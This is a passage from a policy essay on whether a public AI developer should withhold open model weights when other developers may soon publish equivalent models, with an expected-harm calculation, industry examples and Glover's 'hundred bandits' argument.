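None of these governments can make a developer in another country withhold its weights. Defenders of open public models conclude that restraint by one public developer is pointless, since people who want a stronger model will get it from someone else.

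For a model like Apertus, which trails what is already free, the conclusion is nearly right. It is weaker when it rests on what others are expected to publish. Suppose that a public model leads the free ones and would help attackers achieve six more successes in the coming year, as in the earlier example. Four other developers could each publish an equal model during that year, with probability r. If their decisions are independent, the harm that the programme prevents by waiting is at least

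6 × (1 − r)⁴

because (1 − r)⁴ is the chance that none of the four publishes. If one of them does, the programme has still prevented the harm of the months before.

| Chance that each of the four publishes | Chance that none does | Successes prevented for certain, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2% | 0.01 |
| 30% | 24% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 66% | 3.9 |

Restraint is therefore close to pointless in one scenario and achieves more than half of the possible benefit in another. The history of AI gives reasons to expect the first. Seger and colleagues recount that Google, fearing deception, withheld the code for a technique that let image models imitate a particular style. One person reproduced the technique in 11 days and published it.

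More recent evidence is mixed. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba did not release the weights when it unveiled its newest flagship model. The companies were responding at least partly to signals from their government, and Alibaba may also have wanted to charge for its best model, but they did not act as though release was inevitable. Earlier restraint has not come too late to matter, either. The same article cites CrowdStrike security researchers, who said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

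The calculation also treats the developers as independent, but they watch each other closely. If a capstone led the field, it would become the free model that later developers compared their own models with to justify releasing them. Withholding it keeps that standard lower, an effect the table does not count.

"If I don't, someone else will" is an old defence. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), with the example of a hundred bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. They are ashamed of having hurt someone, so the next time each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the village goes just as hungry. The example fits a series of small releases better than it fits Apertus, because a programme that publishes a weaker copy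 of what is already free does not add even a small harm.

A government can also influence other developers in ways that a company cannot. It can require tests of every model that businesses host or sell in its territory, pay for evaluators that several countries share, and negotiate common thresholds with other governments. It would negotiate from a weak position if it had just published a model that failed its own test. It can also announce in advance that it will stop withholding its model once an equally capable one is freely available, so that other governments know what it will do.
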